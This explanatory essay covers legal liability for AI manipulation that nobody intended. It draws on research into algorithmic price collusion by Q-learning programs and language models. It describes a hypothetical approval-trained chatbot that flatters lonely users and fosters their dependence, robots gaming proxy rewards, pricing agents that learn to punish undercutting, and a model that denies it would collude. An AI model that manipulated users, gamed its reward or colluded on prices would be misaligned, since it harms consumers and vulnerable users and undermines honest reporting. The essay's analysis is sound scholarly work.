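# Legal responsibility for AI manipulation that no developer intended, and what the law on algorithmic collusion can teach

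## Harm from optimization and the legal idea of fault

Legal responsibility for unintended AI manipulation concerns who, if anyone, is liable when an AI system manipulates people but nobody who built or ran it wanted it to. The problem arises because developers train many systems to increase a measured quantity, such as sales or user approval, without specifying how. Competition lawyers have argued about a similar problem for about a decade, since programs that set prices can learn to keep them high without any firm agreeing to it. Two invented cases, one about prices and one about manipulation, show what the two problems have in common.

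Two online shops sell the same coffee machine. Each uses its own pricing program, set only to maximize profit. The programs track each other's prices and adjust several times a day. After some months, both have stopped undercutting, because each matched the other's price cuts within hours, so a cut earned little, while high prices earned a good deal as long as both kept them. The machine now sells at a supracompetitive price, meaning one higher than independent competition would produce. The owners have never spoken to each other and may have noticed only that their profits rose. Lawyers and economists call this algorithmic collusion.

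In the other case, a company offers a chatbot for everyday conversation. Users can rate each reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the company trains the chatbot to produce replies that earn more approval. Many of the users are lonely. They tend to approve of replies that flatter them, tell them nobody else understands them, or plead a little when they are about to log off. Over time, the chatbot gives more of these replies to the users they work on. Some users see less of their friends and pay for longer subscriptions. The company wanted people to like its product, and no one there planned to exploit lonely users. This is emergent manipulation, meaning manipulative behaviour that a system acquires through training although nobody who built or deployed it sought it.

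Profit and customer approval are lawful things to pursue. In both cases people chose the end, and no person chose the harmful means.

### Objectives and learning by reward

A system's objective is the quantity that its developer trains or tunes it to increase. For the shops, the objective is profit, and for the chatbot, it is the approval score. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, points out that in machine learning a human always specifies the objective before any learning begins. In older software, a programmer also wrote the procedure for reaching the objective. A machine-learning developer supplies the objective and data, and training computes the procedure.

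One common way to compute it is reinforcement learning. The program tries an action, receives a number, and adjusts so that actions with high numbers become more likely in similar situations. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that gains points for moving a mug closer to the sink and loses points for breaking it. For a pricing program, the situation is the set of current prices, the action is a new price and the number is the profit that follows. For the chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far, the action is a reply and the number reflects the user's approval. Training favors actions that raise the total reward over time, so a pricing program can learn to give up some profit today, by not undercutting a rival, in exchange for more next month.

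The results can surprise developers, partly because the number being optimized only stands in for what they want. A designer who wants a tidy house may reward a robot for reducing visible clutter, and the robot may then score well by putting things in the wrong cabinets or under tables, as Dharna and colleagues describe. The search also covers behaviour that no person would have considered. This is much of its value, but it can produce harmful surprises as well as useful ones. When the Go program AlphaGo played a move that broke the conventions of the game, some expert players thought the operator had made a mistake, but the move helped it win. Developers also cannot simply read the finished program to see what it will do. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the law-reform body for England and Wales, notes that even experts find it difficult to know why such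 a model produces a given output.

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of surprises like these from the work of more than 100 researchers, and concluded that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. Striking anecdotes cannot establish how often it happens, but they show that expertise does not prevent it.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines a system as having an incentive towards a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward during training. Flattering a lonely user raises the chatbot's approval score, so the chatbot has an incentive to flatter even if nobody at the company has thought about it. The chatbot may not act on that incentive, because it may have had too little training data or too short a training run, so nobody can predict from the objective alone whether the harm will occur.

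### The ladder of fault

The law grades wrongdoing partly by the wrongdoer's state of mind. The clearest set of grades is in the *Model Penal Code*, a template criminal statute that many US states have adapted. The New York State Senate's *Culpability; definitions of culpable mental states* sets out the similar definitions that New York has enacted for the upper grades.

Purpose is the highest level of fault. A person acts purposely when causing the result is their "conscious object". *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) repeats a standard example: an assassin who fires from so far away that a hit is very unlikely, but hits and kills the target, has done so purposely.

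Knowledge comes next. The person is aware that the result is practically certain, but is not aiming for it. Someone who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance may not want to kill the passengers, but knows they will die if it explodes.

Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. A hunter is reckless if he shoots at something moving in the bushes while unsure whether it is a person.

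Negligence does not require that a person was aware of the risk, only that they should have been. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) gives the example of a medical diagnosis system trained mainly on data from one demographic group. The company deployed the model without knowing it was poor, because it had failed to build the checks that would have exposed the flaw.

Strict liability, the lowest rung, requires no fault. The keeper of a wild animal pays for the injuries it causes, even if the cage was well built. Strict liability is disfavoured in criminal law, and the *Model Penal Code* allows it only for minor violations and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended it.

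Proof of a higher level of fault satisfies any rule that requires a lower one, so proof of recklessness is enough where the law requires only negligence. The meanings of these terms vary somewhat between countries and branches of law. For example, negligence in an ordinary civil claim means falling short of reasonable care, and the claimant need not show the gross departure that the *Model Penal Code* requires for a crime. The chatbot company could be at any of these levels of fault, depending on what happened inside it.

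| Rung | What the evidence about the chatbot company would show |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Managers chose approval training so that lonely users would come to depend on the chatbot. |
| Knowledge | Managers wanted revenue, but had read enough conversations to be practically certain that the chatbot was playing on lonely users, and left it running. |
| Recklessness | A tester warned of a serious risk of this, and managers understood the warning and released the chatbot anyway. |
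| Negligence | Nobody thought of it, although a careful company would have checked how the chatbot treats lonely users. |
| Strict liability | The chatbot manipulated a user and the user suffered harm. Nobody's state of mind or care matters. |

On the facts as first told, the company is probably in the lower half. *Operational Agency* (2026) takes a similar view of a system built to "maximize user engagement at all costs". If harmful or addictive content foreseeably follows, it suggests, the goal might point to recklessness or negligence rather than specific intent. The company's position can also change after release. Once someone reads the complaints, a harm that nobody had thought about becomes one that the company knows of and tolerates.

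Scale makes fault harder to grade. Ashton observes that a tiny chance of a bad outcome grows large when an automated system repeats the same act many times. If each conversation independently carries a probability *p* of serious harm, the probability of at least one such harm in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is one in ten thousand, the probability over a hundred thousand conversations is more than 99.99 percent. A company that has this figure can be practically certain that it will harm somebody but have no idea whom. The legal definitions do not settle whether that amounts to knowledge or only to awareness of a risk.

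People who choose an end usually choose the means too, and the law treats a chosen means as intended even if the person dislikes it. In machine learning, the company chooses the end and training finds the means, so the higher levels of fault fit these cases badly. Hilbert argues that the developer is still responsible because choosing the objective was an intentional act, and compares the developer to a maker of dice. Someone who makes a die with only one face intends that face, whereas someone who makes a fair die chooses the range of outcomes but no particular throw, and is responsible for a harmful throw at the level of recklessness or negligence. The argument persuasively shows that the developer intended to set the objective, but it gives no grounds for saying that anyone intended the harm.

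Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that if liability depends on intention, a firm might escape it by using an AI program. They recommend two older techniques. The law can presume that an actor intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can judge conduct by an objective standard, such as reasonable care, regardless of actual intentions.

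### Breach, fault and the person who must answer

Discussions of AI harm often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether anyone broke a rule, whether anyone was at fault, and who is legally responsible for the harm.

An example from the Law Commission shows how a rule's wording can make breach depend on fault. UK law makes it a crime to draw people into certain investment agreements with statements that the speaker knows are false or makes recklessly. Suppose a company lets an AI system write to its investors without any employee reading the letters, and the system learns that false statements win more agreements. A prosecutor would have to show that the company knew of the false statements, or that it knew of the risk and unreasonably took it, and the Law Commission thinks either may be difficult to establish. There might then be no crime, even though investors relied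 on false statements. An effect-based rule would simply forbid misleading investors, so the first such letter would breach it.

The law can also hold someone liable who was not at fault. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts under a senior judge, published a non-binding statement on AI harms in July 2026. According to *AI and liability* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce reasons that an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be liable itself, and nobody can be liable on its behalf as an employer is for an employee. But a hospital owes its patients a duty of safe treatment that it cannot pass to others, so it would probably be liable if an AI system harmed a patient, even if it had adopted the system carefully. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) likewise separates a system's legal status from attribution, the legal step that treats its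 behaviour as the conduct of a particular person or firm.

Lawyers speak of a liability gap when no person or firm is liable for a harm. The Law Commission cautions that many harms that people cause also lead to no liability, so a gap needs filling only if leaving it open defeats the purposes of the relevant law.

### Unintended, unforeseeable and uncontrollable harm

A company blamed for harm caused by its AI system may say that it did not intend the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, and that it could not control the system. These are separate claims, and the truth of one is weak evidence for the others.

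Harm is unintended if nobody aimed at it. Both running cases meet that description, and it rules out purpose and nothing else.

Harm is unforeseeable if a reasonable person in the firm's position could not have anticipated harm of that kind. The Law Commission imagines a cleaning robot that passes every test and then, for reasons no one can discover, injures an infant. In the law of negligence, the firm need not have been able to foresee exactly how the injury would happen. It is enough that a robot moving around the same rooms as a child might somehow hurt the child, however unlikely that is. By the same reasoning, the chatbot company could not have predicted any particular sentence, but could have foreseen that training on approval might reward flattery and dependence. If "with AI, unexpected outcomes are expected", as the Law Commission puts it, perhaps every harm is foreseeable. Negligence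 would still differ from strict liability because it also requires carelessness. A firm that took all reasonable precautions is not liable, even for a harm it could foresee, so in practice much of the argument will be about precautions.

Harm is uncontrollable if the firm had no means of preventing or stopping it, and the answer can differ depending on the point in time considered. A company that cannot control each reply may still be able to change the objective, test before release, watch for complaints or withdraw the product. The taskforce did not treat a system's independence as an excuse. According to Pinsent Masons, another law firm, the taskforce's view is that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it does when operating autonomously. The shops are in a slightly different position from the chatbot company because each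 owner can switch off or restrain one program, but the high price depends on both, so neither owner controls the whole pattern alone.

### Why competition law is the comparison

Long before pricing software, economists and judges knew that a few rivals can keep prices high just by watching and responding to one another. This is called tacit collusion or, in US courts, conscious parallelism. Customers pay about what they would pay a cartel, although the rivals have promised each other nothing. Competition law therefore had to decide early whether to condemn the harmful pattern itself or only an agreement behind it. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act, which covers joint conduct, requires an agreement, meaning a meeting of minds. Pricing programs reopened the question because the pattern can now arise without their owners knowing. Lawyers have since proposed broadening the idea of agreement, examining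 the program instead of the minds behind it, and considering the responsibility of whoever supplied the software.

The law on manipulation has no comparable set of worked-out answers, which is the reason for borrowing from competition law, but the fit is imperfect. The coffee-machine price takes two firms, and liability under competition law depends on what passed between them. The chatbot company acts alone towards its own customers, so there is no agreement to look for. High prices can also be measured, at least in principle, against the price that competition would have produced. Manipulation has no agreed definition, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, and some proposed definitions require intention.

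## How pricing programs reach high prices that nobody asked for

### When high prices hold without an agreement

The two shops selling the same coffee machine can keep prices high because they compete repeatedly. Economists model this as a repeated game, in which both sellers choose a price, collect a profit and then choose again knowing what the other charged. Suppose each shop earns 10 per period when both charge the competitive price and 16 when both charge a high one. A shop that undercuts while its rival charges the high price earns 22 in that period, because it takes most of the customers.

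If there were only one period, undercutting would always pay. Over many periods, it depends on how the rival responds and on how much the shop values later profits. The discount factor, δ, measures how much later profits count: a profit of 1 in the next period is worth δ now, so a patient seller has a δ close to 1. Suppose the rival charges the high price until it sees a cut, and the competitive price for ever afterwards. Game theorists call this a grim-trigger strategy. Keeping the high price is then worth

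16 + 16δ + 16δ² + … = 16 / (1 − δ)

while undercutting earns 22 once and 10 in every later period:

22 + 10δ / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that the high price pays at least as well if 16 ≥ 22(1 − δ) + 10δ, which simplifies to

δ ≥ (22 − 16) / (22 − 10) = 0.5

Both shops must be at least this patient, or one of them will undercut the other. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version for two sellers and shows that the patience required rises with the price they are trying to hold, since undercutting a higher price brings a larger immediate gain.

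Sellers must also notice each other's cuts. If the rival detects a cut only with probability ρ, the threshold in this example becomes 6 / (6 + 6ρ), so a rival that misses half of all cuts raises the required patience from 0.5 to about 0.67. Pricing software makes both conditions easier to meet. A program that checks rival prices every hour misses few cuts, and profits an hour from now are worth almost as much as profits now.

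The condition shows only that high prices can last once sellers charge them. Charging the competitive price forever is just as stable, and the algebra does not show how two sellers who have never spoken would move from competitive prices to high ones. Experiments with learning programs address that question.

### How Q-learning works

Q-learning is one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price it could charge. In pricing experiments, the situation is usually the pair of prices from the previous period. Each entry estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price in that situation and choosing the best available prices afterwards. Every period has four steps:

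1. The program finds the row for last period's prices.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest entry in that row, but sometimes picks a price at random in order to explore.
3. It records the profit, π, and the new situation, *s*′.
4. It revises the one entry it has just used, by the rule

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [π + δ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *s* is the old situation, *a* is the price charged, and α is the learning rate, which sets how much weight the new evidence gets. The bracket adds the profit just earned to the discounted value of the best entry in the new row.

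Suppose δ is 0.95 and α is 0.15. In the row where both shops charged the high price, the entries for keeping it and for undercutting are both 320, the value of earning 16 a period forever. The program tries an undercut and earns 22. The rival has tended to respond to cuts by cutting its own price, so the best entry in the new row is only 290. The bracket comes to 22 + 0.95 × 290 = 297.5, and the entry for undercutting falls to 0.85 × 320 + 0.15 × 297.5, or about 316.6. Keeping the high price now has the larger entry, so the program will normally choose it the next time it is in this situation, even though nobody wrote a rule against undercutting.

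Mathematicians have proved that Q-learning finds the best policy for a single program in an unchanging environment, if the program explores enough. The proof doesn't apply when a rival program is learning too, because each program's environment shifts as the other changes its behaviour. Researchers therefore have to run the programs to find out what prices they settle on.

### The founding experiment

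Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put pairs of Q-learning programs into a simulated market. Each program sold one product at a unit cost of 1 and could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price (about 1.47) to slightly above what a monopolist selling both products would charge (about 1.92). The programs remembered only the previous period's prices, which gave each a table of 3,375 entries. They chose at random at first and explored less over time. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and ended a session once neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods.

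They measured the outcome by the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A Δ of 0 means full competition, and a Δ of 1 means the programs earn as much as a monopolist would. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, Δ ranged from 0.7 to 0.9, and it was 0.85 in the setting the researchers examined most closely. If the competitive profit is 10 and the monopoly profit is 16, a Δ of 0.85 means a profit of 15.1.

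High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. To rule this out, the researchers waited for prices to settle and then forced one program to undercut the other for one period. The other program cut its price in the next period, and both then returned to the old level, usually within five to seven periods. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. The forced cut was chosen to earn as much as possible in that one period, but in more than 95 percent of cases it reduced the program's overall profit. Economists call the rival's response a punishment, although the rival is only charging the prices that its table rates highest after a cut.

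Two further findings support that reading. After a small forced price cut, both programs cut prices further before raising them again, which would be unexpected if they were simply drifting back to their resting point. And most of the extra profit disappeared when the researchers removed the programs' memory, so they could not respond to a cut, or greatly reduced the weight the programs gave to future profits (δ). At a δ of 0.35, the profit gain was 16 percent, and the coarse grid of prices could account for up to 12 points of that.

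The programs learned to punish a price cut with a short price war and then return to high prices. This is milder than grim trigger, in which the punishment is permanent. While programs still explore, one will eventually undercut the other by accident, and a permanent punishment would then keep both at low prices.

More rivals weakened the effect without removing it. The profit gain was 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four. The effect weakened most when a seller entered and left the market at random, which reduced the gain to below 60 percent and made undercutting profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

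### High prices without threats

Calvano and colleagues reserve the word collusion for high prices held up by reward and punishment. Programs can also reach high prices when no punishment is possible. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) describe two Q-learning programs that can charge only a high or a low price and have no memory, so neither can respond to the other's price cuts. While both charge the low price, they earn little, and each program lowers its estimate of that price's value. The estimate for the high price stays the same, because a program updates only the estimate for the price it charges. Eventually the low price's estimate drops below the high price's in both programs at about the same time. Both switch to the high price, earn more, and raise their estimates of its value. At some point one program randomly charges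 the low price and finds undercutting profitable. Both programs then return to the low price, and the cycle starts again. Prices are above the competitive level on average. Calvano and other researchers have called this "spurious" collusion.

Poor estimates of demand can also lead to high prices. A program that ignores its rivals when it estimates how customers react to prices will tend to underestimate how many it loses by charging more, so it charges too much. High prices can arise in a third way when only one seller's program learns. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) cites a result that a seller with a simple fixed strategy can produce high prices against a program designed to keep its regret low. A program's regret is how much more it would have earned by acting differently, given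 what its rival did.

Customers pay the same high price whether or not the threat of retaliation sustains it, but the threat matters for evidence. An investigator who forces a price cut and waits for retaliation would find it in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, but could find nothing in a market of programs without memory. Retaliation can also be ambiguous evidence. According to Conjeaud and colleagues, Epivent and Lambin (2024) noticed that Q-learning programs also cut prices after a rival raises its price, even when they have settled on prices below the competitive level. If programs cut prices after any disturbance, the cuts are weaker evidence that they have learned to protect a high price.

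High prices that programs reach without threats are also easier to disrupt. In most earlier experiments, both programs changed their prices at the same moment. Conjeaud and colleagues gave each program its own random clock and varied how often the two updated together. For programs without memory, the extra profit vanished when the two updated independently. A program that switched to the high price earned little because its rival was still charging the low one, so it switched back.

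Programs with memory were better at keeping profits high when timing was irregular, depending on which price data they had. When each program had only the rival's average price since its own last update, independent timing removed nearly all of the extra profit and nearly all signs of punishment. When each had the rival's current price, profits stayed very high and punishment persisted, however irregular the timing. Online shops publish their current prices, which a rival's program can read, so irregular timing would do little to protect the coffee-machine buyers.

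### Language models that set prices

Q-learning programs start with no knowledge and need long training, so many critics doubted that firms would use them. Language models arrive already trained on large amounts of text, including textbooks on competition. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, set prices in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. Two separate copies competed for 300 periods. Each was told in everyday language to maximize long-run profit, and was given the prices of the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits for those periods, and the notes it had written for itself. The instruction did not mention collusion or retaliation, and the copies could communicate only through their prices.

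The researchers compared two versions of the instruction, with 21 runs of each. One repeated the importance of profit and told the model to avoid actions that undermined it. The other pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to markedly higher prices and nearly monopoly profits. The first version didn't mention that lower prices sell more, but the models that received it said so when the researchers asked. A shopkeeper choosing between these two ordinary instructions would have little reason to expect that one would lead to higher prices than the other.

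Models given the first instruction wrote more often in their notes about avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected prices, the researchers rewound completed runs to an early period and replaced the model's plan with a sentence advising against a price war. Prices rose by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. Sentences recommending undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. The effects were modest, but their opposite directions suggest that the content of the notes influenced the price.

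Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the first instruction. The average price was 1.79, and the average profit was equivalent to a gain of about 43 percent on the scale used by Calvano and colleagues. That is well below what Q-learning programs achieved, but the language models took 300 periods instead of hundreds of thousands. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it would not, so asking a model how it would behave would not have warned anyone.

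In these experiments, both sellers usually had the same model and similar instructions. Keppo and colleagues tested sellers that differed. They ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 periods per run, using a version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. They set the sellers' patience by writing a discount factor into the instructions. They then ran some pairings again, five times each, with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The table gives average prices relative to the competitive level.

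| Pairing | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one told to ignore the future | +10% | +36% |
| Both patient, but only one sees the rival's past prices | +7% | +42% |
| Both told to ignore the future | about 0% | −29% |

Differences between sellers reduced prices in both columns. DeepSeek's prices remained only slightly above the competitive price, which fits the word "fragility" in the paper's title. GPT-5-mini, the more capable model, still charged 36 to 42 percent more than the competitive price, so "fragility" seems too strong a word for its results.

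With three DeepSeek sellers, prices were 36 percent above the competitive level, higher than with two sellers, but they were only 11 percent above it with four and 3 percent with five. When DeepSeek was paired with a Q-learning program, the two never settled, and prices ended 2 to 8 percent above the competitive level. Pairing a larger language model with a smaller one made little difference, because the smaller one came to follow the larger one's price.

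An instruction to avoid collusion lowered GPT-5-mini's prices to around or below the competitive level in every pairing, and almost to cost in three of the four. Milder wording may have much less effect. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 only to prefer earlier profits to later ones, the average price stayed at about 1.69. A firm also has little commercial reason to include an instruction that removes its margin, and Keppo and colleagues doubt that an authority could check whether the firm had included one.

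### Evidence from real markets

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt pricing changes of the kind such software tends to produce. Most of these changes occurred around 2017. Margins rose at stations that adopted the software, but only where they had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

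Better tracking of costs or demand probably does not explain the higher margins, because it should also have raised margins at stations with no rival nearby, and it did not. But stations may have adopted the software for reasons that would have raised their margins anyway, such as growing local demand. To address this, the researchers used adoption decisions at brand headquarters to predict adoption at each station. This method isolates the software's effect only if headquarters' decisions did not affect local margins in some other way, such as through a new pricing policy introduced at the same time.

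The published study reports these effects as its main result. The often-quoted figure of 28 percent, for markets with two stations that both adopted the software, comes from a 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues. The researchers observed prices but not code, so they could not tell whether the software had learned to punish price cuts, followed a matching rule that a person had written, or reached high prices without any threat.

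Petrol markets also offer some evidence on timing. Since 2001, Western Australia has required stations to change their prices simultaneously, once a day. Conjeaud and colleagues cite several studies that link this rule to higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany made petrol prices more visible to consumers without requiring simultaneous changes, and a study found that this increased competition. The contrast is consistent with the simulations, although the two countries differ in many other ways and the Australian scheme began long before learning software.

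Automated pricing was already common in online retail by 2015, when more than a third of the vendors in a sample of about 1,600 best-selling Amazon products used it, according to research that Calvano and colleagues cite. *Algorithmic pricing facilitates tacit collusion* (Musolff, 2022) is the most often cited study of online retail, and its title states its conclusion. Price records from online marketplaces can show which seller moved first and whether others followed, but not, by themselves, whether a program learned to behave that way or a seller configured it to. That difference matters a great deal for deciding who is at fault.

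### How likely autonomous collusion is

The sceptics' best-known objection is that the programs take too long to train. At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs needed 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if prices change every five minutes. Profits began to rise much earlier, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first, but coordination learned against one rival transfers poorly to another. When the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time. According to a summary by Conjeaud and colleagues, Eschenbaum and colleagues (2022) found that Q-learning programs trained outside the market in which they would operate did not price collusively there.

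Most of this objection doesn't apply to language models, which reached high prices within 300 periods in the study by Fish and colleagues. Q-learning may not need so long either. Hartline and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Luo and others in which several kinds of program, including Q-learning, reached high prices much faster when they started from pre-trained strategies.

A second doubt is whether a sensible firm would keep such a program. Several researchers have found that rivals can exploit Q-learning programs, and Abada and colleagues (2024) noted that more advanced algorithms earn more than Q-learning without colluding. If so, competition between software suppliers might remove the collusive programs. But the programs in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues left rivals little to exploit once they had finished learning. On average, each earned only about 0.2 percent less than the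 most it could have earned against its rival's final strategy.

The objection that the simulated markets are too simple is harder to answer. Real sellers' costs change in ways their rivals cannot see, so a program may be unable to determine whether a rival that cuts its price is undercutting or has found a cheaper supplier. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that this could make high prices harder to sustain, but they did not test it. Real markets also often have more than four sellers, who use different software and enter and leave the market. But the experiments also leave out some things that would make collusion easier. Fish and colleagues blocked every channel of communication except prices, and they point to a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models that could communicate in other ways did so to collude.

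Firms have begun to use generative AI for pricing, and Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, a large Chinese second-hand marketplace, as examples. Keppo and colleagues consider these uses too recent to have produced public data on a useful scale, so nobody can yet say how often autonomous collusion occurs. Existing evidence suggests it is most plausible where two to four sellers use similar software and can see each other's current prices, such as petrol stations in a small town or two online shops selling the same coffee machine. It is much less plausible in a crowded market whose sellers use different programs and know little about one another.

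## What competition law means by agreement, and what it leaves lawful

If the owners of the two shops had met and agreed on a price for the coffee machine, they would have broken competition law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. Their programs kept the price high without any such meeting, and under present law the owners have probably done nothing unlawful. The main prohibitions apply to rivals who act together, and lawyers disagree about what counts as acting together when software sets the prices.

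### Agreement and concerted practice

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, all of which require at least two parties. Bill Baer, a former US antitrust official, described the agreement that section 1 requires as "a conscious commitment to a common scheme", in Senate testimony that Sethi quotes in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*. The agreement doesn't have to be signed, because a firm can accept a rival's proposal by acting on it, and a court can infer a tacit agreement from that conduct. A tacit agreement to fix prices is unlawful, unlike tacit collusion, despite the similar names.

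In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, restated the rule that once a claimant proves competitors agreed to fix prices, a court does not examine the agreement's effect on the market or what the parties intended.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and the UK's Competition Act 1998 both cover agreements and a looser category, the concerted practice. Rivals engage in a concerted practice when they knowingly cooperate instead of facing the ordinary risks of competition, even without an agreement. There must still be some interaction between them. The Maltese lawyer Ian Gauci explains in *When Prices Align and No One Has Spoken* that parallel prices alone have not been enough since the *Wood Pulp* judgment of 1993, because firms that merely react to the same public prices are competing.

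These tests depend less on intent than on contact, meaning communication between competitors, direct or through a third party, about how they will compete. Suppose two shopkeepers who have had no contact each hold a high price, hoping the other will notice and do the same. They are acting deliberately but lawfully. Suppose another two agree on a price by phone because they are afraid of going out of business and want only to cover their costs. Their motive is better than the first pair's, but they have broken the law, and a US court would not consider their reasons.

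The coffee-machine owners would still escape section 1 and Article 101 if a person, rather than a program, had found the high price, and even if the owners had hoped for it. Their state of mind would matter if they had been in contact, since a firm cannot join a scheme it knows nothing about.

### Why rivals may watch and follow each other

The US Supreme Court said in *Brooke Group* (1993) that firms engaged in conscious parallelism, or tacit collusion, may in effect share monopoly power, but that this is "not in itself unlawful". According to Sethi, the usual justification is that any rule against tacit collusion would do more harm than good, because courts could not reliably identify it or order a sensible remedy.

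Parallel prices are ambiguous evidence. Suppose two petrol stations raise their prices on the same morning. The wholesale price may have gone up overnight, so that each would have charged more whatever the other did, or each may have raised its price only because it expected the other to follow. The prices would look the same either way, so a court would have to know what each station would have charged if its rival had behaved differently. Prices also move together in highly competitive markets, so a rule against parallel pricing would catch many firms that compete hard.

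Even a court that was sure of the facts would still need a workable remedy. It can order members of a cartel to stop talking to each other, but it cannot sensibly order a petrol station to ignore the prices of the station across the road, because the station would then ignore its rival's price cuts too. The court could set the price itself or restrict the publication of prices, but judges are poorly placed to set petrol prices, and customers need published prices to find the cheaper station.

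Both problems concern how hard it is to intervene, so the case for tolerance would weaken if software made intervention easier. Sethi argues that it does, because experts can test a program and a court can forbid a harmful design without dictating a price.

### Rivals who agree and leave the rest to software

The competition scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke divide algorithmic collusion into four scenarios. Rivals may use software to carry out an agreement they have already made (the messenger), rely on a common supplier (hub-and-spoke), separately install programs that react predictably to each other (the predictable agent), or use programs that learn to coordinate by themselves. *AI and collusion* (2026), a guide from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, describes the same four.

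The messenger scenario, in which people make an agreement and software carries it out, is the easy case. In 2016 the authority found that two online sellers of posters had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon Marketplace and had set their pricing software to follow the agreement. Their conduct was as plainly illegal as any other cartel. The coffee-machine owners' case would also belong here if they had first made an agreement over lunch.

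### Rivals who share a supplier

In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, a common supplier (the hub) has a separate contract (a spoke) with each rival. A US court can condemn the rivals for fixing prices only if there is also a rim, meaning an agreement among the rivals themselves.

Very little contact can be enough under European law. In *Eturas* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a case about Lithuanian travel agencies that sold trips through a shared online booking system. The administrator sent a message through the system announcing a 3 percent cap on discounts, and changed the software to apply the cap. The Court held that courts could presume an agency that knew of the message had taken part in a concerted practice, unless it publicly distanced itself, reported the matter to the authorities or produced other evidence, such as a record of regularly giving larger discounts.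 Sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it, so a national court would need some further evidence that the agency knew of it.

An agency could therefore break the law by reading a message and doing nothing. Yet Gauci points out that the booking platform carried the restriction but did not invent it. If the software had learned to hold discounts at 3 percent without notifying anyone, an agency would have had no message to know about and nothing to distance itself from.

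Sharing confidential data can also count as contact between rivals. The Competition and Markets Authority warns that rivals who pass sensitive information to each other through a pricing supplier may be breaking the law, and so may the supplier. A firm is at risk if it could reasonably expect a recommended price to draw on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody has told it where the price comes from. That is close to a negligence standard, since it depends on what the firm should have realized.

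US courts have been less receptive. Two regular visitors to Las Vegas sued a group of hotel owners and Cendyn, which licenses a pricing program called GuestRev to hotels. GuestRev uses a hotel's own prices and occupancy, can add competitors' public prices, and recommends room rates at least once a day. Hotels could apply its recommendations automatically or override them, and Cendyn advertised that hotels accepted 90 percent of them. The visitors alleged that room prices had risen as a result.

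The plaintiffs made two claims. The first was that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its prices, which would have been a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The trial court dismissed this claim because the complaint contained too few facts to suggest such an agreement, and the plaintiffs abandoned their appeal on it. The hotels had adopted the software one by one over about ten years from 2004, which would not have helped the claim. The second claim was that Cendyn's separate licences with each hotel, taken together, restrained trade.

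The Ninth Circuit rejected the second claim in August 2025. It accepted that a licence is an agreement, but held that section 1 also requires the agreement to restrain competition in the relevant market. These licences required hotels to pay for the software but not to follow its price recommendations. Hotels were free to choose the program even if they knew that their rivals already used it. The judges compared Cendyn to a market-research firm that tells several hotels that guests like to sleep late. Each hotel may then charge extra for a late check-out, but each still wants to win guests from the others.

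The comparison is not entirely convincing, because guests' sleeping habits do not depend on what a hotel's rivals do. A program that reads rivals' prices may learn how those rivals respond to a price cut, and in experiments by Calvano and colleagues that was enough to make undercutting unprofitable. Hotels would still want each other's guests but would have less reason to compete for them on price.

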